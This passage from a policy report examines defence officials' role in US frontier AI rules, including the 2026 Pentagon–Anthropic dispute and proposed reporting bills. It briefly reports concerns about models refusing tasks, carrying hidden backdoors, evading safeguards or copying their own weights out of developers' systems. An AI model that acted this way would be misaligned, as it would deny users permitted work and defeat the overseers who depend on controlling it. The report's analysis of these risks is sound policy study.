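It is also unclear how much influence the group's members will have. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that the president's announcement gave no indication of the group's authority, and the reported charter refers to recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Some influential Republican senators had not heard of the plan before the announcement. If the report leads to a bill, those senators will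 have more influence over it than most of the group's members.

### The six forums compared

| Forum | Political leaders | Intelligence agencies | Technical testers | Military operators | Acquisition professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forum on national security, 2023 | Senators as hosts | No serving official | No serving official | Retired officers invited to speak | No serving official |
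| Homeland Security board, 2024 | Advisory seats | None | None from government | None | None |
| Commerce consultation on open weights, 2024 | Duty to consult the Secretary of State | Open call for comments | Open call for comments | Open call for comments | Open call for comments |
| S. 5616, 2024 (lapsed) | Under secretary decides | Duty to coordinate with the NSA | Duty to coordinate with NIST, CISA and the nuclear agency | No required role | No required role |
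| Warner bill, 2026 (proposed) | Commerce and Treasury secretaries choose voting members | Vote, through the NSA director's choice | Votes, through the choices of NIST and CISA | No reserved seat | No reserved seat |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Three vice chairs and other members; voting rules unknown | Director of National Intelligence as chair | None reported | None reported | None reported |

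Defence contractors have no column because they are not officials, but they were better represented than the officials who buy from them. Palantir, Anduril and the aerospace manufacturers' association were represented at the Senate forum, and Northrop Grumman had a seat on the Homeland Security board.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has closer ties to the security services than to military procurement. It is part of the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it grew out of a task force whose advisory board in 2023 included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director.

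When the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI. The laboratory's scientists advise the armed forces on technology and test it for them, so they count as defence practitioners, though not as buyers. The American testing body had made a similar link three months earlier by forming a task force on national security testing that included both the NSA and the CDAO. Little is publicly known about what the CDAO contributed.

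British buyers have a forum in the House of Commons Defence Committee, but its inquiry was on a different subject, how the country could develop AI for its forces. The committee took evidence from the Ministry of Defence, companies and academics. Its January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it was doing, and discussed the difficulty smaller suppliers have in winning contracts.

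This was the kind of evidence Dahlgren wants legislators to hear. However, the committee was mainly concerned with how the ministry should adopt AI, rather than with what duties the developers of frontier models should have. The comparison suggests that committees can fairly easily get practitioners to testify about their own work. That testimony must still reach the people who write rules for AI companies, which does not seem to have happened in Britain either.

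### What the lists leave out

Much advice to governments is private. Sacks still advises Trump on AI, and so does Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to the AFP report in ETV Bharat. Neither holds one of the four leading posts. A membership list also wouldn't show who made the phone calls that apparently stopped the signing of an executive order in May.

The Pentagon has its own advisers. In June 2026, Hegseth appointed a new Defense Policy Board, which is supposed to give the department's leaders independent strategic advice (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer*, 2026). Another body, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, replaced two older boards and has 33 appointees, according to a Department of War announcement. If either board tells Hegseth that a rule on AI models would hurt military supply, he can raise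 the point with the Super Intelligence Force, and the public may never find out that it came from the board.

The same people can also appear in several places. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, sits on the Defense Policy Board and on the president's council of science advisers, whose creation Fortune (2026) reported. Before joining the government, Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen's firm, which invests in both AI and defence companies. These connections aren't secret, and they don't prove that the firm shapes policy, but someone who looked only at the Super Intelligence Force's membership would see Kupor as a personnel director and miss these connections.

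Some people have moved between defence and the technology industry. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A year later the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. OpenAI can draw on Nakasone's knowledge of signals intelligence when it comments on a bill, but the comment will still count as one from industry. The reserve officers fit the definition of a defence practitioner only on the days they serve, and they work for suppliers the rest of the year.

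Lists of participants can also exaggerate influence. A cabinet secretary who belongs to a task force may send a deputy or say nothing, and an agency with a legal right to be consulted may receive a draft only the night before it is published. Finding out how often this happens would require meeting minutes or interviews with those present.

### Who is missing, group by group

Political leaders ran or would run nearly all of these forums, and they appear to hold every government seat in the Super Intelligence Force.

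The critics who say that intelligence officials have a growing part in civil AI policy are largely right, at least about the executive branch. Intelligence agencies had no serving representative at the Senate forum or on the Homeland Security board, but the 2024 bill would have guaranteed the NSA a role, Warner's bill would give it a vote, and the Director of National Intelligence now leads the administration's work. Six such different forums can't establish a trend by themselves. The NSA's role under the June 2026 order also suggests one, though the FRONTIER Act does not.

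Both Senate bills give technical testers a large role, and testers do much of the work under the June order. But no reported member of the Super Intelligence Force comes from CAISI or NIST, which is odd because the group has to write about standards for advanced models. Anyone who thinks testing agencies should lead has better grounds to complain about the group's membership than Dahlgren does, since the Pentagon at least has Michael and Hegseth in the group.

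Military operators took part only after retiring, and as guests. None of the bodies described in these bills and announcements has a place for someone who currently runs military systems in the field.

As far as the public record shows, no acquisition professionals have taken part. Dahlgren was right on this narrow point in 2024, and the forums created since have not changed that. There may be exceptions at a lower level, such as his own private roundtables. Acquisition professionals may never have asked to take part, and a serving official usually needs permission to speak in public, so their absence doesn't show that anyone shut them out. Michael is probably their best route into the February report. He negotiates with the AI companies himself, but he would have to ask the people who manage the contracts what happens to a system in service when a model becomes unavailable.

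## When the customer sets the rules

The Department of Defense can influence AI developers without taking part in any forum, because it buys from them. In 2025 it announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A company that wants such a contract has to accept the department's terms, which no legislature has to approve first. In early 2026 Anthropic refused one of those terms, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of how much power the department has as a customer.

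### How a contract works as a rule

The simplest tool is the wording of the contract. Developers normally have customers agree to a usage policy, which lists things they may not do with the model. In an AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract to buy AI services. That clause would make the law the only limit on how the armed forces used a model.

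The department can also set security conditions that a company must meet before it gets classified work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency cleared it to support top-secret projects. Reporting duties apply during the contract and might, for instance, require a company to tell the department if someone steals a model's weights.

The department's harshest tool is exclusion. Any customer can stop buying, but two federal statutes also let the department keep a risky supplier out of its contractors' work on sensitive systems. A software firm that had built an excluded supplier's model into a product for the Army would have to remove it, so the supplier would lose customers that had no objection to it.

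These tools are much faster than regulation. Hegseth only had to sign a memorandum, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days just for writing the first rules.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled mostly for the company, but neither side disputed most of the facts she set out.

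American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser terms than the commercial version. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

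The department did not object to this at first. In June 2025 it approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work, and in July the CDAO signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

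Dario Amodei, for Anthropic, and Emil Michael, for the department, spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft clauses. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds, because he thought Claude was not reliable enough given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was never written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law is a weak safeguard. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

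Michael objected to how exceptions would work. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for one. No commander would want to wait for a vendor's answer during an operation, so the department's refusal is understandable. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

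### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a product that endangers the armed forces would not also be essential to them.

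Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted an order for the designation. He also forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

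Michael wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation afterwards, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On Thursday the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to all contracts with the defence industrial base.

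In 2026 the department also asked contractors to certify that they were not using the products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It told some contractors to remove the products from certain systems and deliverables, as the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

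The effects spread beyond the armed forces. On the day of the two posts, the government's purchasing agency announced it was suspending Claude on its AI platform for federal agencies, and the personnel office blocked access. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. That is a litigant's estimate of its own losses, but even a fraction of it would exceed most of the fines in the bills before Congress.

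### The suppliers who accepted

In May 2026 the department announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". That phrase is close to the wording Anthropic had refused, which suggests that the terms of Hegseth's January memorandum had become the normal condition of doing business with the department.

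Some of the eight may have kept safeguards of another kind. On the day of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that a news site later published. Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge.

Michael has said the change went well. In September he told reporters that troops using Maven, Palantir's military data system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, Vincent reported. He was describing a migration he had ordered himself. Still, the department did find replacements within months.

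The department kept some ties with Anthropic, however. News reports in April indicated that the NSA had begun using Mythos while the rest of the department was removing Claude. The armed forces also relied on Anthropic's models during the Iran war, even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael said Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and patching software flaws. That explanation makes sense if the worry is that a model will refuse an order in combat, but it is harder to reconcile with his own memorandum, which warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a model controlled by "a hostile party".

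### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives executive agencies a similar power.

The California court suspended the measures on March 26. On April 8 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during a war.

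The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| Point at issue | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the department skipped | Central safeguards | Harmless error |
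| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

The wording of the statutes explains much of this. The D.C. Circuit held only that FASCSA is broader than section 3252, without rejecting Lin's reading of the latter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

The courts disagreed about motive, and Michael's memorandum contains support for both views. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for a role in approving operations. This supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the dispute was about a contract. But he also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin's view that the department was retaliating against speech.

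Neither ruling requires the department to buy Claude, and Lin expressly left it free to choose other suppliers. The dispute is over what else it may do to a company whose terms it dislikes, and for now FASCSA allows a lot. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers can now be used against an American company whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

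Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The basis for this prediction is thin, since it relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

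The district court's ruling forced the department to give up one of its two designations, but its view of the company has not changed. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, CNBC asked Michael whether the company was still a supply chain risk. "Definitely", he replied, and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions go beyond the two conditions in the court record.

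### Whether a usage limit endangers supply

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argues that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. It adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

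This resembles Dahlgren's worry about relying on a single supplier. The size of the danger depends on what the company can do. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter a deployed model, shut it down or read the department's prompts. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere in the middle of an operation, and argued instead that the company might train unwanted behaviour into a later version of Claude. The D.C. Circuit thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court also mentioned cases in which Claude had refused tasks, including some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,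 but that agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The department is right that a refusal trained into a model is harder to deal with than a clause in a contract. Its lawyers can read and reject a clause, but a trained refusal may first appear in a situation nobody thought to test. However, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the companies that replaced Anthropic also train their models to refuse some requests. If hidden refusals are the danger, excluding one supplier does little to help, and the department needs to test every supplier's models.

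The exclusion may also affect how other companies behave. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior security officials asked the D.C. Circuit on October 20 to reconsider, arguing that developers will hesitate to adopt any safeguard the department might dislike. Nobody has shown that a company has dropped a safeguard for this reason. But a supplier that saw what happened to Anthropic would have a commercial motive to do so, and the public might never hear about it.

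### How Congress would use purchasing

Some members of Congress want to use the department's spending to make developers more careful. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

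A covered company would have to describe its security measures and say who has access to its model weights. It would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked to. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour once it knew the problem was material. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete. California's SB 53, by comparison, normally allows 15 days to report a serious incident.

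The sponsors seem to want different things from the bill. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks stressed insider threats and foreign theft. A reporting duty can serve both purposes. It also helps the Pentagon as a buyer, because officials cannot plan for a fault that the developer does not disclose.

Gillibrand's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656, 2026), concerns the department's own conduct. It would require the secretary to designate certain military uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the department's systems, autonomous weapons and some analysis of people inside the United States. The list includes much of what Anthropic and the department fell out over.

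Before the department used AI in one of these ways on a real mission, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had met the bill's requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review, procedures for operators to override the system and a fallback if it fails. The official would have to rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is a serving officer. The department would normally tell the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of such applications. In extraordinary circumstances it could tell them up to 48 hours afterwards.

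The bill's definition of a high-consequence application includes "mission-critical logistics and sustainment" as an example, but the list of categories that the secretary must designate leaves it out. The secretary could still add it as a source of "major mission failure".

S. 4656 also defines incidents broadly, to include stolen weights, poisoned training data and a model's attempts to copy its weights out of the developer's systems. The definition also covers a large, undisclosed increase in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or do AI research. Civilian testers would like to know about such an increase too, but in the bill "undisclosed" means not disclosed to the Defense Department.

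Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on June 2, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee the same day. The Banks–Gillibrand bill was a new proposal in October. Both bills, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

The annual defence authorisation act is a more promising vehicle, because Congress passes one every year. Section 1533 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to form a team from several of its offices to assess and oversee the AI models it uses. The House bill for 2027 includes a programme on AI incidents, though in November members were still arguing over what else to put in the annual bill.

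### Where purchasing stops

A supplier has strong reasons to obey its customer, and the customer can act within days, but purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the department. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, for example, so the Banks–Gillibrand duties would probably not apply to one of the developers whose models worry the government most. When the department excludes a supplier, it can no longer use purchasing rules to make that supplier report.

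The $100 million threshold raises a similar difficulty. The 2025 contracts were worth "up to" $200 million each. All four companies would be covered if the threshold counted that ceiling, but a company might stay below it for years if only money spent counted. A small laboratory with a dangerous model and no military customers would be outside the rules either way.

Contract rules also change easily. The department accepted Anthropic's two conditions in July 2025 and treated them as a national security threat eight months later, under the same president and secretary. A future secretary could withdraw the "any lawful use" clause as quickly as Hegseth introduced it. A statute would be more dependable for developers who need years to plan a model and officers who need years to field a system.

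The more basic objection is that a customer writes terms for its own benefit. Hegseth's clause removes limits on use and does nothing to make a model safer for anyone else. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would produce safety information, but the companies would send it to the Pentagon, which could keep it from the public. The public might still benefit indirectly, because a company that tightened the security around its weights to satisfy the department would presumably make them harder for anyone to steal.

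### Who made the decisions

Career staff and acquisition offices did most of the early work with Anthropic. A defence security agency vetted the company, the department tested its models, and the CDAO signed the 2025 agreement. Before March 2, 2026, nobody in the department had recorded any supply chain risk.

Political leaders made the decisions that followed. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause, set the deadline and announced the designation. Michael, another political appointee, ran the negotiations and then wrote the assessment of the company he was negotiating with. The department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI, but the regulations had not changed.

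Acquisition officials had a formal role in the process. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consult procurement or other relevant officials. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the chief information officer signed a joint recommendation for the designation, which stated that this consultation had taken place. By then Hegseth had announced the result and called it final. Michael's four pages contain the government's whole rationale, so if a contracting officer warned about the cost of removal or suggested a milder measure, that advice had no visible effect. The department also had to explain which less intrusive measures it had considered, and the district court found no such explanation in the record.

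Contracting officers, the officials with the least visible influence on the policy, then had to apply it contract by contract. A contractor has no duty to remove Anthropic's products or certify their absence until a contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq.

Former officials said more in public. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, and the 17 who wrote in October included people with experience of defence procurement. Omidyar Network, which helped pay for Dahlgren's brief, joined a group of investors and businesses on Anthropic's side. Serving procurement officials are largely missing from the public record of the case, even though the law gave them a role in the decision.

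## What broader participation would involve

Bringing defence practitioners into the debate over frontier AI rules makes sense only if they know things that legislators, testers and AI companies don't. Surveys of officers and audits of military purchasing suggest that some do, but that this knowledge is scarce and people in defence disagree with each other a good deal.

### What officers think about relying on AI

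Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran an experiment in October 2023 with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system in a large war (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the system's precision, how far a human controlled it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in the system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

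Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when human and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. It fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it by about as much. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no measurable difference.

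That last result offers little support for the assumption that officers would trade oversight for speed because of China. But Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had already warned that officers may approve of AI weapons they don't trust.

The sample was also small. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which Lushenko also wrote, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and they do not represent the armed forces as a whole. They judged hypothetical military systems, and nobody asked them what rules AI companies should follow.

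In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested behaviour as well as opinion. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under in nine countries, all of whom had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, some of it wrong, from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

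The cadets changed 14 percent of their answers and the public 23 percent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest military training may be the reason.

There are other explanations. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent, so they had less reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets' reaction to testing is more useful for the debate over rules, because it suggests that future officers would pay attention to developers' test results if developers were required to publish them. But cadets have not yet commanded a unit in the field or managed a contract.

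### No single defence view

Lushenko repeated his experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted military AI more than the senior officers did and accepted lower accuracy, especially when the system contributed most to the mission. In Finland, surveys of officers on the General Staff course in 2023 and 2025 found strong support for military AI as long as humans stayed involved. The same officers were sharply divided on whether a war fought only in cyberspace was likely soon, according to *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*.

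American officials and former officials disagree about policy too. Jack Shanahan supported SB 1047, for example, whereas Cameron Stanley opposes unilateral restraint.

Some of these disagreements arise because officials have different jobs. A programme manager may want a developer to publish a model's weights, while an NSA analyst may want them kept secret. If a law asks the Department of Defense for a single view, the answer will come from whichever office wins the internal argument, and legislators may never hear the other side. A law could avoid this by asking named offices for separate answers.

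### What buyers know, and what they lack

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Defense Department, and the 44 associated contracts and agreements. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they may not be typical, but the officials who ran them raised practical points that rarely come up in arguments about frontier models.

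Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure for AI, said the usual pattern of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't suit AI. The team running Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had trouble identifying which data rights it needed to allow competition later. It held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, but still wanted more training.

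Some officials with established programmes said the government should prioritise owning its data over acquiring the algorithm. Those who managed some of the most sophisticated systems thought the vendor's service affected results more than the algorithm's quality did. If they are right, Dahlgren may overestimate how much the department would lose from a limit on publishing weights, provided its contracts secured the data and the service. Several of GAO's cases used older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, so the point may not hold for large language models. Still, these buyers' views are a useful correction to the case for open weights.

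Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had too little access to technical experts. The Defense Department did not require its staff to record what they learned from buying AI, including which contract clauses worked. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation to change this, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July 2026.

Two earlier audits found similar gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) reported that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. The Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to write their own once the CDAO had acted. By May 2025 the CDAO had drafted a decision aid, which was still under internal review.

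A second audit titled *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, December 2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department planned to label those jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027. All three of the audit's recommendations were still open in August 2026, though the department had partly carried out one.

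The House chairman's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require civilian acquisition staff to stay proficient in AI, and those in critical jobs would have to demonstrate their proficiency with more than a training certificate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, welcomes this in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* but points out that the department itself would decide what AI literacy means. The group also says the changes would help the people who buy AI more than those who build it.

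Other reforms could leave buyers knowing less. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), Gledhill warned that the defence bill then before Congress would reduce the cost data that contractors disclose and the testing of their claims. Without that data, officials could tell legislators little about how a rule would affect prices.

### Ways to take part

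Officials can take part in rule-making in several ways that require much less than a seat on a board.

| Form | Who would take part | What they could change | Time, clearances and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft rule | Programme offices through their department; retired officials and contractors directly | Definitions, thresholds and exemptions | Weeks; no clearance needed; outside comments are public, internal ones usually are not |
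| Testimony | Officials whom a committee invites | What legislators know before they vote | Days of preparation plus permission from superiors; usually public |
| Secondment | A tester, cost analyst or contracting officer on loan to a civilian regulator | Drafts and test methods | Up to a year or more of a scarce person's time; often needs a clearance; outsiders see little |
| Joint exercise | Operators, maintainers, developers and regulators | Emergency plans | Months to prepare; classified versions shut out most civil groups |
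| Duty to consult | Reviewers whom the department chooses | The reasoning, and sometimes the result | A fixed delay; the advice is often secret |
| Voting seat | One senior official, or someone that official picks | The decision itself | A lasting commitment; needs a clearance if the evidence is secret |
| Published estimate of a rule's effect on defence supply | Cost analysts and programme offices | The evidence that everyone else uses | Probably months the first time; officials can redact sensitive parts |

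Submitting comments or testifying takes little effort, but superiors control what a serving official says in public, and the White House budget office normally reviews departments' testimony before Congress hears it. Audits provide a way around these controls. Officials described their difficulties to GAO without appearing at a hearing, and GAO reported their problems by programme. A committee drafting a frontier AI bill could ask GAO to put the committee's questions to programme offices.

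Secondments do more to improve drafts because the seconded official is there when drafters write the definitions. Under the 2024 Senate bill, eight bodies would have seconded staff, and a later bill could add an acquisition office. Finding someone to lend would be difficult because the department can't fully identify its own AI staff.

An exercise would be a good way to test an emergency power. Officials who rehearsed the sudden suspension of a model might discover which repair depots depend on it, and could write an exemption or arrange a substitute before an emergency.

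The published estimate has a precedent in energy policy. President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13211 of 2001 requires agencies to prepare a statement of energy effects for certain major rules. A similar statement of defence supply effects could list how many military systems use models the rule covers, which other suppliers could serve them, and how long testing a replacement would take. The department would probably have to keep some of this secret, since GAO chose its defence cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. But totals would often be enough for a legislator, and a critic could check the reasoning.

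A voting seat offers more power but may add little knowledge. Its holder would probably be a senior official with many other duties, and the other members would not learn from a single vote what a programme office knows. An estimate combined with a duty to consult would bring more of that knowledge into the debate and leave the decision with civilians.

### How export licensing handles disagreement

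American export licensing already combines a civilian decision with a defence review. An exporter of sensitive technology applies to the Department of Commerce, and other departments can object and escalate the dispute. President Clinton set up this process in Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). In his message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Revisions to the Export Control Regulations* (1995), Clinton said he was acting under emergency powers because the previous export control statute had expired. Congress passed a new statute in 2018, but the main steps have stayed much the same.

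The order lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any application. It gave the same right to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which later became part of the State Department. The steps in a case that the departments dispute all the way are as follows:

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| The reviewing departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
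| The chair of the Operating Committee, whom Commerce appoints, decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that disagrees appeals | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department appeals again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, made up of department heads, decides by majority | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department head appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

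Some delays, such as a check on the foreign buyer, don't count towards the 90 days. A department that misses its 30-day deadline loses its chance to object. The first appeal must be signed by a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, and the next by the head of the department. This discourages minor disputes, since a junior reviewer has to persuade a senior official that the case is worth appealing.

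### A licence to publish weights

Congress could borrow these steps to require developers to get a licence from the Commerce Department before publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would probably need to pass a new law to do so, because export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public.

A developer applies, and on day 9 Commerce sends the application to the other departments. The NSA examines whether the model would help attackers, and nuclear weapons specialists at the Department of Energy assess it in their own field. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment asks programme offices whether any system needs the model and what they would use instead.

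The 30 days might be enough for the NSA, which gets no more than that with a model under the June 2026 order. They would not be enough for the acquisition office if it first had to find out which systems use open models, so it would need to keep an up-to-date list of them.

Under the 1995 procedure, the Defense Department has to make one recommendation by day 39. If the NSA opposes publishing a model's weights and the acquisition office favours it, the secretary or a deputy has to choose, and Commerce might hear only the result. A law on publishing weights should therefore require the department to forward both assessments.

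If the Defense Department recommends refusal but the chair of the Operating Committee approves the licence on day 53, the department can appeal. If it loses a majority vote on day 69, it can appeal again, and if it loses again on day 85, the president decides. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sits on the final board without a vote, so an operator could speak there, but an acquisition professional could speak only through the secretary of defense.

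Ninety days is a long time for a model that may be out of date within a year, but the agencies would use all of it only if they kept disagreeing. The weights would have to stay private during that time, because nobody could recall them once they were released.

The precedent also limits outside scrutiny, which should concern defenders of civilian control. The law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and the 2018 statute exempts most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary court review. A law on model weights could copy the deadlines and appeals but require Commerce to publish the reasons for its decisions.

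The procedure deals with one application at a time, so it would not help much in setting the threshold. A public draft with a supply estimate would be more useful for that.

### Spectrum and foreign investment

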